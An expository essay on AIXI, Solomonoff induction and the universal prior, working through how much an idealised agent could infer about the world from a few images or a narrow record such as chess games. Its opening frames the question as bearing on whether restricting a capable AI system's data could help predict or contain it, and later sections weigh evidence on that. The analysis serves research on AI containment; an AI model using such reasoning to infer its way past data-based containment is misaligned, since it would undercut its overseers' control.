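# AIXI and how much of the real world can be inferred from very little data

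## AIXI, the universal prior and what counts as minimal data

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns and acts with unlimited computing power. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs, gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that its experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, and theorists have since used it as a standard for how much any learner could infer from given evidence.

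Suppose such an agent receives only three photographs, or only the moves of a thousand chess games, typed as letters and digits, with no picture of a board and no information about the players. It might conclude that there is light, gravity and a planet with people on it, or only that neighbouring pixels tend to match or that some symbols never follow others. How much it should believe about the rest of the world matters in practice because, if little data means little knowledge of the world outside, limiting what a very capable system sees could be a way to predict or contain it.

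The ideas behind AIXI are much older than AIXI itself. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces them to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations; to William of Ockham, who advised discarding all but the simplest; and to Bayes and Laplace, who first tried to put inference from experience into formulas. In 1964, in "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference", Ray Solomonoff combined these ideas with the theory of computation to get a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. Hutter added actions and rewards in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), under the name AIξ. The current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".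 The argument about very small data sets developed on internet forums, after the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a claim in 2008 about three video frames of a falling apple.

### Programs, description length and Bayes' rule

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, a device with a finite table of rules that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine once it has read a description of it, so one universal machine is enough to run every program there is. A program here is just the string of bits that the machine reads. Theorists pick one universal machine, the reference machine, and measure all programs on it. (Picking a different one shifts every measurement by a limited number of bits, which matters more the shorter the data.)

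The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A thousand bits that alternate 0101… have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a thousand coin flips almost always have high complexity. There are 2^1000 strings of that length but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. A string can still look random and have low complexity. In his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter gives the string 14159265358979… and asks what comes next. Someone who only counts digits will find each of them about a tenth of the time and call the string random, but someone who recognises the decimals of π can name the next digit with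 confidence, and so can a short program.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should shift belief among several hypotheses. Each hypothesis H starts with a prior weight P(H) and gives the data D some probability P(D|H). Its weight after the data, the posterior weight, is the product of the two, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one:

$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

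In a simple example, three hypotheses about a string of bits each start with a third of the weight: the bits alternate starting with 0, a fair coin produces them, or they are all 0. If the data are 0101, the alternating rule gave that string probability 1, the coin gave it 1/16, and the all-zeros rule gave it 0. After rescaling, the alternating rule has 16/17 of the weight and the coin has 1/17. The all-zeros rule has weight 0, and no later data can raise it.

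The equal thirds were chosen without justification, which is a well-known gap in the method. Hutter points out in his slides that Bayes' rule doesn't specify the prior weights. There are infinitely many computable hypotheses, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite, even though equal weights look harmless with only three.

### The universal prior and Solomonoff induction

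Solomonoff's answer was to let description length set the weights. Write ν for any rule that a computer can use to assign probabilities to strings, and ν(x) for the probability it assigns to the string x. The universal prior gives ν the starting weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so every extra bit of description halves the weight. Adding up what all the rules assign to x, each in proportion to its weight, gives the universal mixture:

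$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The sum stays finite because theorists use machines on which no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights can't add up to more than one. The formula follows Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the data, since no computable rule starts with a weight of zero. It also roughly follows Ockham's preference for simpler explanations.

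The three hypotheses from before show the effect. Suppose the shortest description of "alternate" takes 6 bits, that of "fair coin" 4 bits and that of "all 0" 3 bits (the numbers are made up, but the pattern is general). The starting weights are then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/8. Multiplying each weight by the probability its hypothesis gives to 0101 yields 1/64, 1/256 and 0, so alternation is now four times as probable as the coin. The coin's weight halves with every bit because it gives each bit a probability of 1/2, while alternation's two extra bits of description lower its weight only once, at the start. The probability that the next bit is 0 is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10. Two more alternating bits would raise alternation's share from 4/5 to 16/17.

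Predicting in this way is called Solomonoff induction. It uses the universal prior to predict sequences and involves no actions or rewards. It can also be defined by feeding the reference machine fair coin flips in place of a program and letting M(x) be the probability that its output starts with x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up at the start of the flips with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs again dominate. The probability that y follows x is then M(xy)/M(x). The two versions agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes, and most writers use them interchangeably. Solomonoff also proved that the predictions converge on the truth whenever a computable rule generates the sequence, though this result mostly concerns long sequences.

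Another of Hutter's exercises is to continue the short sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The obvious answer is 5, from the rule $x_i = i$. But the rule $x_i = i^4 - 10i^3 + 35i^2 - 49i + 24$ also gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and then 29. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the preference for 5 comes entirely from the prior, which gives the polynomial less weight because it has more arbitrary numbers in it and takes more bits to write down. The polynomial keeps its small weight until a fifth number arrives.

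### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff induction only watches. AIXI also acts, and what it does can change what it sees next. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lays out the exchange in numbered cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. Rewards can be very scarce: +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it, 0 at all other times. All the actions, observations and rewards so far make up the agent's record. The next action then comes from a single line:

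$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The letter q stands for a program that plays the part of the environment. U(q, a₁..a_m) is the string of observations and rewards that the reference machine prints when it runs q on the agent's actions. The condition under the last sum admits a program only if its output matches everything in the record so far and also matches the particular future under consideration.
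- Each admitted program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. This is the universal prior again, with programs that respond to actions in place of rules for passive strings.
- The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle m. The gap between them is the horizon, and someone has to fix m in advance. (Other versions have no last cycle and count later rewards for less.)
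- The alternating max and Σ run through every possible future in order of time. Where the agent will choose, the formula takes the best action. Where the environment will respond, it averages over the responses.

A toy case shows why the order matters. An agent faces two doors, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing. Among the programs that fit the record, those with the reward behind the left door have 4/5 of the weight, and those with it behind the right door have 1/5. With one cycle to go, the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. With two cycles to go, an agent that had to choose both moves in advance would pick left twice and expect 1.6. AIXI's second max comes after the first observation, so the agent can switch if the left door is empty, which raises the expected reward of going left first to 4/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 1 = 1.8.

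The formula doesn't divide by the total weight, because dividing every option's value by the same number wouldn't change which is largest. A program drops out of the last sum as soon as its output disagrees with the record. Hutter describes this elimination as how AIXI learns, so the formula has no separate learning step. Every q is deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

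### An ideal that no computer can run

AIXI is incomputable. Evaluating the last sum exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print the right output, and no general method can determine this for a program that has run for a long time without printing anything. Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". A computer can produce a series of guesses that settle on the right action in the limit, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a cut-down version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t, but even its computation time grows in proportion to t·2^l. A much rougher approximation has learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman from scratch. *From AGI to ASI*, a survey from Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,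 2026), reports that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive, and compares the position to having thermodynamics without a recipe for an engine.

Why bother with it, then? Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, answers with a story about chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in the 1830s that no machine could play the game, since no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote down a procedure that would play perfectly on a large enough computer, by searching the whole tree of moves. A machine didn't beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon understood what the task was and Poe didn't. A reader who posts as gjm objected, in the comments under the dialogue, that the comparison is too kind to Solomonoff. Shannon's search is finite, and he could have built hardware that played a weak game with a small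 piece of it. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation, and gjm doubts that any truncated version big enough to be useful would run even on a computer made from the whole observable universe. (Another reader offered the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as a truncated version that people do use.)

gjm's objection seems right as far as engineering goes. It does less harm to the question of what a few photographs support, which is a question about evidence and would remain if computing were free. It does mean that the ideal transfers to real systems unevenly. If AIXI could work something out from a handful of bits, it doesn't follow that anything buildable could. If AIXI would be left undecided, more computing power won't rescue a real system with the same bits, though extra knowledge or a lucky bias might. AIXI's optimality is also an average. Genewein and colleagues are careful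 to say that other agents can beat it in particular environments, and that what no agent can beat is its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior.

AIXI can't represent itself as part of its environment, because every hypothesis in its sum is computable and AIXI isn't. The standard model therefore places the agent outside the universe it makes inferences about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is one recent attempt to fix this.

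### Environments and worlds

AIXI's hypotheses are all environments, meaning programs or probability rules that turn the agent's actions into its inputs. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape, which the other can't read, where it keeps what Hutter calls its "secrets". The formula compares the environment's output with the record and does not use the contents of the environment's work tape.

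This matters a great deal for the chess games. One program might contain the rules of chess and a crude statistical model of how players choose moves. Another might simulate a star, a planet, the evolution of life and a chess club, and then print the moves from the club's archive. If both print the same symbols now and always will, then for AIXI's purposes they are the same environment. They are very different worlds, where a world is a fuller account of what exists, and the environment is the part of it that the agent can meet. (The simulation also has to spend bits on finding the club and turning its archive into input, so the two programs needn't be equally long.)

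Rathmanner and Hutter accept this gap, writing that someone who only wants to make good decisions needs to care about the predictions and not the models behind them. Hutter likewise treats any ontology, meaning any list of what exists, as implicit in the programs. That is reasonable for a theory of prediction, but AIXI's formula predicts the next input without determining what is out there. To work out how likely it is that a planet exists, for example, somebody would have to add up the weight of all the surviving programs that contain one. That requires a standard for when a computation contains a planet, which the theory doesn't supply.

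Small experiments have the same structure. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter put simplified relatives of AIXI on a square grid of tiles. At each step the agent receives four bits, one for each direction, which show whether the adjacent tile is a wall. The agent loses 1 point for walking and 10 for hitting a wall. A dispenser somewhere on the grid gives 100 points with some fixed probability, and its tile looks exactly like an empty one. The agent reads 0000 on every tile with no walls next to it, so it can't tell from the reading alone which of those tiles it is on.

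### Three senses of "minimal data"

People who ask what an agent could infer from "almost nothing" can mean quite different things by it. What separates them is how the evidence moves the weights. Aslanides and colleagues write Bayes' rule as a step that the agent repeats for each new input e:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}\,w_\nu$$

The new weight of a hypothesis is its old weight times the ratio of the probability it gave the input to the probability the whole mixture gave the input. If all the surviving hypotheses gave the input the same probability, this ratio is one and the weights don't change. The length of a record can therefore be a poor guide to how much can be learned from it.

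1. The record may contain few bits. The four numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 are a case, and so is a single reading on the grid. A grid of six by six tiles with two kinds of tile has 2^36 possible layouts, about 70 billion. Four-bit readings can't single out one of them in fewer than nine steps, even if every bit brings fresh news.
2. The record may contain many bits that are mostly redundant. Yudkowsky's dialogue works with camera frames of 66 megabits, so three frames come to about 200 million bits, which is hardly "few". But if the camera faces a blank wall, a short program can reproduce the second and third frames from the first, and hypotheses that already expected the wall to stay put gain almost nothing on one another. Pure static has the opposite character, since no program compresses it, and yet it may teach just as little. Hypotheses that all call it a fair coin keep their relative weights however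 long it lasts.
3. The record may contain many bits from one narrow domain. Ten million chess games can settle the rules of chess beyond any reasonable doubt and support fine predictions about how people open and blunder. Two hypotheses that agree about chess and disagree about rainfall come out of all those games with the same relative weights they had at the start.

A narrow-knowledge system is one whose data are of this last kind, covering a single restricted domain such as a board game or a collection of number sequences. How much it can infer about anything else depends on how much the world outside the domain affects the data. An archive of chess games, for example, could contain evidence about human bodies. If blunders become more frequent late in long games, the hypothesis that the players get tired would explain the pattern, while the hypothesis that they are tireless machines would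 need some other explanation for it.

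## How much a short record can teach

Bayes' rule puts a ceiling on the belief that any one hypothesis can gain from a short record. With the universal prior as the starting point, the posterior weight of a hypothesis ν after a record x is

$$w(\nu\mid x)=\frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

The top of the fraction can't exceed $2^{-K(\nu)}$, because ν(x) is a probability. The bottom can't be very small either. The universal mixture adds up the contributions of every program whose output starts with x, so, as Hutter points out, it is at least as large as the contribution of the shortest one, which is $2^{-K(x)}$. Together these limits give

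$$w(\nu\mid x)\;\lesssim\;2^{K(x)-K(\nu)}$$

where the sign ≲ allows for a constant factor that depends on the reference machine but not on the record. A hypothesis that takes many more bits to describe than the record does will therefore have almost no weight, however well it fits.

Suppose the record is 20 bits long. Some program lists those bits, with a few extra to mark where the list ends. Hutter's general limit on the length of such a program is the length of the string plus twice the logarithm of that length, plus a constant, which comes to about 29 bits here if the constant is small. A hypothesis of 1,000 bits then has a weight of at most about $2^{-971}$, or one part in 10^292, even if it predicted all 20 bits with certainty. Its weight would still be tiny if the constant were a few hundred bits. The competing programs include ones that list the 20 bits and then print zeros forever.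 These are poor explanations, but they fit the record and are much shorter.

The exponent contains K(x), not the length of x. A thousand zeros have a very short program, so they may give less support to a complicated hypothesis than 20 irregular bits do.

The ceiling also applies to one hypothesis at a time. A million hypotheses of 1,000 bits each might all include atoms, and together they could have a million times as much weight as one, which adds about 20 to the exponent. There can be vastly more than a million programs of that length, so the inequality can't show that a broad claim is improbable. After 20 bits of data, an agent might reasonably assign some probability to "something complicated is producing this" while assigning almost none to any particular complicated hypothesis.

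### From 20 bits to a photograph

A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds 7,372,800 bits before compression. Most real scenes compress well, but even if this one shrank to a million bits, the inequality would set no useful limit on the weight of a 1,000-bit hypothesis, because the upper bound would be far above one and no weight can exceed one. So the size of the record doesn't rule out learning physics from a single image.

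Having enough bits is necessary for learning a law but far from sufficient. A false law of gravity that takes 1,000 bits to state has the same ceiling as a true one of the same length. A frame of pure static has the highest ceiling because it can't be compressed, yet it contains no evidence about gravity.

What the inequality leaves out is how well the hypothesis predicts the record, because its derivation replaced ν(x) with one. Putting ν(x) back gives a stricter version:

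$$w(\nu\mid x)\;\lesssim\;2^{\,K(x)-\left[K(\nu)+\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)}\right]}$$

The expression in square brackets is the length of a two-part description of the record. The first part states the law, and the second supplies whatever the law doesn't determine. If a law gives the record a probability of 1/8, for example, three bits are enough for the second part. Up to a constant, the total length is at least K(x). Hutter treats this fact as central to the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models.

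The stricter ceiling is also fairly close to the actual weight. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives a gap between K(x) and $-\log_2 M(x)$ that grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. For 7.4 million bits, that logarithm is about 23. A hypothesis therefore has substantial weight only if its two-part description is close to the shortest possible description. Most of the bits in a photograph's description will specify things like the position of each leaf, which no law of physics determines by itself.

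### What a longer law has to save

Comparing two laws is simpler, because the mixture cancels out. For laws A and B,

$$\log_2\frac{w(B\mid x)}{w(A\mid x)}=\log_2\frac{B(x)}{A(x)}-\left[K(B)-K(A)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the number of bits that B saves in describing the record. The bracket is the number of extra bits needed to state B. If B is the longer law, it becomes the more probable one only when the first term is larger than the bracket.

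Suppose law B adds a small correction to law A's account of how objects fall. B takes 200 more bits to state than A, but it saves an average of 0.01 bit on each video frame by giving the frame a probability about 0.7 per cent higher. These savings equal B's extra length after 200/0.01 = 20,000 frames.

| Frames seen | Bits saved by B | Odds of B against A |
|---|---:|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | about 1 to 10^60 |
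| 10,000 | 100 | about 1 to 10^30 |
| 20,000 | 200 | even |
| 21,000 | 210 | about 1,000 to 1 |

At 30 frames a second, the first 20,000 frames take about eleven minutes and the next 1,000 take about half a minute. Someone who checked only which law was ahead would see A lead for about eleven minutes and B become almost certain soon after.

The 0.01 is invented, and everything depends on it. A camera close enough to measure the correction accurately might save 100 bits a frame, and then two frames would do. A camera too coarse to register it would save nothing, and the odds would stay at 1 to 10^60 for ever. So it doesn't help much to ask how many frames an agent needs without also asking what the frames show. (The dispute over the falling apple is largely about this.)

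B also has shorter competitors. A 20-bit adjustment to A might happen to save most of the bits that B saves, and B would then have to do better than the adjusted A. This is probably the usual difficulty with photographs. They are compressible largely because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and a short statistical rule can exploit that without any physics. A complete physical hypothesis also has to specify where the camera is and how light becomes pixels, which takes more bits, though A and B could share most of them.

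### Half the remaining hypotheses

In *That Alien Message*, the 2008 essay that contains the falling apple, Yudkowsky writes that one more bit of data "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses", with hypotheses weighted by their probability.

This is easy to check when every hypothesis is deterministic. Suppose that hypotheses with a share p of the weight predict that the next bit is 1, and the rest predict 0. With probability p the bit is 1, and a share 1 − p drops out. With probability 1 − p the bit is 0, and a share p drops out. The expected loss is

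$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

which is largest at p = 1/2, where it is exactly one half. The statement is correct. (Hypotheses that give the bit some intermediate probability lose weight by degrees instead of dropping out, and the expected shift is then no larger.)

A single bit can remove much more weight than expected. With p = 0.99 the expected loss is about 2 per cent, but if the bit is 0 it removes 99 per cent of the weight. A bit to which the agent gave one chance in a million leaves a millionth of the weight, about as much as 20 evenly balanced bits would leave. The expected loss also uses the agent's own probabilities, so someone who already knew that the improbable bit was coming would expect a much larger loss.

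A record can eliminate only so much, however. Among deterministic programs, the share of the weight that survives a record x is M(x), which is at least $2^{-K(x)}$. This limit and the ceiling on a complicated hypothesis come from the same fact. The average case is limited too. An n-bit record has $2^n$ possible values, and the expected surviving share is the sum of the squares of their probabilities. That sum is smallest, at $2^{-n}$, when all the values are equally likely. So before seeing 20 bits, an agent can't expect them to leave less than about a millionth of the weight.

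*That Alien Message* adds two more limits. A redundant message can't convey more than its compressed version, and a bit can't convey anything about a quantity with which it has zero correlation across the probable worlds. The second limit should require statistical independence, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a quantity is 0 whenever the bit is 0, and either +1 or −1 with equal chance whenever the bit is 1. The correlation is zero, but the bit reveals whether the quantity is 0.

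Yudkowsky's larger point is that a limit can exist and still be far above anything people are used to. He compares it to a supernova's power output, which is also bounded. He adds that any bit with even the tiniest correlation to some part of the environment gives information about that part. That is true, but the amount can also be tiny, so a short record can be relevant to a question and barely change an agent's probabilities. Suppose each bit in a record is 1 with probability 0.51 if a planet exists and 0.49 if it doesn't, independently of the others. One bit moves the agent's probability that the planet exists from 50 per cent to 51 or 49. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about 8,600 such bits on average.

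### Solomonoff's error bound

People sometimes cite Solomonoff's convergence theorem as evidence that his method learns quickly. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, gives it in this form, where μ is the computable rule that really generates the bits and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the bits before step t:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

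The universal mixture's error at each step can be measured as the squared difference between the probability it gives to a 0 and the probability μ gives, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce. The sum of these errors over all time is at most about 0.35 times the description length of μ.

Legg shows that the total squared error is at most half the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). Since μ is one of the rules in the mixture ξ, dropping all the others leaves ξ(x) ≥ $2^{-K(\mu)}$μ(x). The logarithm is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, and the total squared error is at most half of that.

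Because the total error is finite over infinite time, the errors must shrink towards zero with probability one. This is a strong result about long-run prediction, since it holds for every computable rule and the agent needs no advance knowledge of the rule. For deterministic sequences, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) states that the total number of wrong guesses, over all time, is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of any program that generates the sequence.

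The bound on total squared error constrains predictions very little over short records. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total can be as large as about 347. The squared error at each step can't exceed one, so the bound would allow completely wrong predictions for the first 346 steps. It would also allow an agent to treat a deterministic sequence as a fair coin for 1,386 steps, since each step would add only a quarter. Over 20 steps the total can't exceed 20 whatever the agent predicts, so a limit of 347 rules nothing out. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that bounds of this kind "say nothing about the nth prediction itself".

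A cleverer proof could not close the gap in general. Consider all the sequences that consist of 20 arbitrary bits repeated forever. If they are all equally likely, no method can guess any of the first 20 bits correctly more than half the time, because it is still finding out which sequence it is seeing. After that, a good method might hardly ever be wrong.

The bound also depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine alters the bound only by a constant, but Leike notes that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. Legg notes that in Bayesian methods generally, the prior becomes an issue mainly when data sets are small or models are complex. Suppose one person thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, and another puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of fair. After four heads in a row, the first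 person gives the double-headed coin a probability of 94 per cent and the second gives it 1.6 per cent. After 20 heads, both are at least 99.9 per cent sure of it. An agent with only four observations can be just as dependent on its prior, and the theorem can't be used to determine which prior is right.

The theorem covers only predictions, so even when the errors have become small, they don't distinguish between worlds that produce the same inputs. Leike also proves a stronger kind of convergence, in which the agent's beliefs about the entire infinite future of the input sequence become correct, but these beliefs still don't single out one world behind the inputs.

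The agent also never becomes completely certain of a simple pattern. After it has seen only ones, the universal mixture still gives a little weight to programs that print ones up to some point and then switch. Programs that switch at an easily described point are shorter, so they get more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a zero is slightly more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million takes fewer bits to specify, though the probability is negligible in both cases.

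### Redundancy and diminishing returns

A longer record doesn't help much if a short program could have produced the extra part from what the agent already had. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one complicated image, whose shortest description takes about a million bits. At the start, the bound on total errors is proportional to that length. Once the agent has seen the image, the bound on future errors depends on how many bits it takes to describe the rule given the image. The rule "keep copying it" takes very few bits, so the agent should make almost all of its errors during the first image.

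The ceiling on complicated hypotheses behaves in the same way. A hundred copies of the image contain a hundred times as many raw bits as one, but the shortest program that outputs them all needs only the million bits for the image and perhaps a dozen more to repeat it a hundred times. The other 99 copies therefore raise the ceiling by about a dozen bits.

Cameras are noisy, so repeated frames of the same scene are rarely identical, and averaging them removes some of the noise. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, averaging a hundred frames makes each measurement ten times as precise, which adds about 3.3 bits of information about each quantity measured. The benefit of more frames falls off quickly, since the next 3.3 bits take 10,000 frames in total and the 3.3 after that take a million.

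Returns diminish even when the data contain no noise. In the earlier example with the alternating string 0101…, the rule "alternate" started with 1/13 of the total weight under the made-up description lengths. That share can't exceed one, so even an infinite alternating record can multiply it by at most 13, or 3.7 bits of evidence. The first four bits of the record raised the share from 1/13 to 4/5, which accounts for 3.4 bits of evidence. The rest of the record, however long, can add only 0.3. The odds against the fair coin keep doubling with every bit, but once a hypothesis has nearly all the weight, better odds hardly change what the agent predicts.

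An agent learns most from data that partly repeats, because data with no repetition has no pattern to find and data that repeats perfectly contains little more information than the part being repeated. In *That Alien Message*, aliens send a picture as flickering stars, in groups of 32 bits, and the second group differs from the first in only seven places. If that rate were typical, an agent that expected each bit to match the one in the same place in the previous group about 78 per cent of the time would need around 24 bits for each group instead of 32. Over the 4,194,304 bits of the picture, this would save roughly a million bits, far more than the few hundred needed to state the rule. The people in the story use these repetitions to work out that they are looking at a grid.

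Later pictures in the story add less and less information. The second rules out one of the two leading theories within 128 bits, and the third forces a major revision because it shows how the objects accelerate. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as everyone predicted. Yudkowsky invented the story, so it isn't evidence that real data would behave this way. But it fits the mathematics, in which a new picture matters only to the extent that the surviving hypotheses disagreed about it.

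The decline needn't be permanent, because an environment can produce a simple pattern for a very long time and then switch to something complicated. Rathmanner and Hutter note that no agent can know in general how closely the future will resemble the past. Their bound on future errors therefore depends on how much the record so far helps to describe the true rule. When the past doesn't help predict what comes next, the bound stays almost as high as it was before the first observation.

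## Why many worlds fit the same record

Infinitely many worlds fit any record, however long it gets. More data will let an agent distinguish some of these worlds, but others will remain indistinguishable whatever it observes, so it can remain uncertain about which of them it is in.

### Three kinds of tie

Suppose that in one world the chess federation will soon allow players to castle out of check, and in another world it won't. Both worlds produce the same archive of a thousand games, but their later games differ. AIXI treats the two worlds as different environments, so it can rule out the second once it sees a game in which somebody castles out of check.

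Now suppose that club players choose the moves in one world, and in the other a computer always chooses exactly what those players would have chosen. The tie between these worlds is permanent because they will always produce the same inputs. AIXI treats them as one hypothesis, as with the simulated chess club earlier.

Two worlds can also tie over a hidden fact. For example, the same people might play the same games in both worlds, but one world also contains a galaxy so distant that its light never arrives. The galaxy has no effect on the inputs, so here too AIXI has only one hypothesis for both worlds. The galaxy can't affect what AIXI does either, because AIXI's reward arrives through the same channel as its observations. People do care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after they die, but AIXI's formula counts only the rewards AIXI receives.

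A tie between two worlds is permanent only if both would give the agent the same inputs no matter what it did. If two worlds differ only in the contents of a locked box that the agent could open, the tie is not permanent, but it lasts as long as the box stays shut. The tiles that all read 0000 in the grid experiments are a milder case, because an agent can start to tell them apart by walking until it meets a wall.

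Programs that make the same predictions act as a single hypothesis in AIXI's formula. Its last sum includes both a program that simulates club players and one that simulates a computer imitating them. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. Both give every input the same probability, so no input can change that ratio, and the formula uses only their combined weight.

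Someone could still read that ratio as a judgement about which world is real, and for hidden facts this can give sensible results. A program that applies uniform laws to a simple starting state will produce galaxies beyond the agent's view without extra instructions, whereas a program that leaves them out needs more bits to specify where to stop. The universal prior ignores running time, so it doesn't penalise a bigger universe for being slower to compute. On this reading, the unseen galaxies probably exist. But that judgement comes entirely from the prior, and no observation could correct the prior if it were wrong.

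### A rule that changes after n steps

The ties that matter for prediction are temporary ones, in which two hypotheses fit all the data so far but disagree about future data. The best-known example in philosophy is a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if somebody has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue. The puzzle is why people should expect the next one to be green, when the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue fits the same observations and predicts a blue one.

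*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a binary sequence that starts with ten zeros, which fits both the rule "zeros for ever" and the rule "ten zeros, then ones". In Python, the first rule takes two lines and the second takes six, because it needs a counter. Neth offers these as toy examples and doesn't claim that they are the shortest possible programs. If the reference machine resembles Python, the universal prior gives a higher probability to another zero than to a one.

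A short calculation gives the size of that preference. After a run of n zeros, written $0^n$, the probability that a one comes next is $M(0^n1)/M(0^n)$, where M is the coin-flip version of the universal prior.

The numerator depends on K(n), the length in bits of the shortest description of n. Any program that prints n zeros and then a one also describes n, since we can run it and count the zeros, so it can't be much shorter than K(n) bits. The shortest one isn't much longer either, because one short piece of code, the same for every n, turns a description of n into such a program. Its length is therefore K(n) bits, give or take a constant. Longer programs also contribute, but by the coding theorem they increase the numerator by at most a constant factor.

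The denominator hardly matters. It can't exceed one, and it can't fall below the weight of the program that prints zeros for ever, which is the same for every n. So

$$M(1\mid 0^n)=\frac{M(0^n1)}{M(0^n)}\approx 2^{-K(n)}$$

up to a constant factor. This is the calculation behind the earlier comparison of a million identical bits with 982,093 of them.

Suppose a record consists of about a million zeros. For most numbers near a million, the shortest description takes about 29 bits by the general limit for 20-bit strings, ignoring the constant, so the chance that the next bit is a one is about one in 500 million. If there are exactly $2^{20}$ zeros (1,048,576), the description "two to the power of twenty" might take only 15 bits, which would raise the chance to about one in 33,000. A change of rule is more probable after a number of zeros that has a short description, and which numbers have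 one depends on the machine.

Laplace's rule of succession treats the source as a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The chance of a one after n zeros is then 1/(n + 2), or about one in a million here. These chances have an infinite total over all future steps, so under the rule a one is certain to turn up eventually, however many zeros came before. Rathmanner and Hutter use the rule to illustrate what philosophers call the confirmation problem. Under the rule, the general law "always zero" starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. The universal prior gives the law a positive weight, and its chances of a one, $2^{-K(n)}$, have a finite total, so an agent that keeps seeing zeros can become confident that they will never stop.

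That confidence grows very slowly, because each new zero eliminates only the rules that predicted a one at that step. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to describe "zeros for $10^{100}$ steps, then ones" than to describe "zeros for ever". The rule with the change then has about a millionth of the weight of the rule without it. That ratio stays the same for $10^{100}$ steps, because until then both rules predict every bit perfectly. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so some rules of this sort always remain. After $n$ zeros, the chance of a change at the next step usually falls faster than $1/n$, but the chance of a change at some point in the future falls more slowly than any computable function that shrinks to zero.

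Simplicity ranks these rivals but doesn't eliminate any of them. Only an observation can do that, and the observation that would eliminate a rule with a late change hasn't been made yet. If the change comes, the agent will almost certainly predict that step wrongly. It makes only finitely many such errors on any computable deterministic sequence. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* proves the same for any computable source on which someone who knew the source would make only finitely many errors.

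### Near-ties and exact ties

Many of the surviving rules have almost the same weight. A rule that changes after 1,000,000 zeros and one that changes after 1,000,001 can differ in length by only a few bits, because either number can be described as the other plus or minus one.

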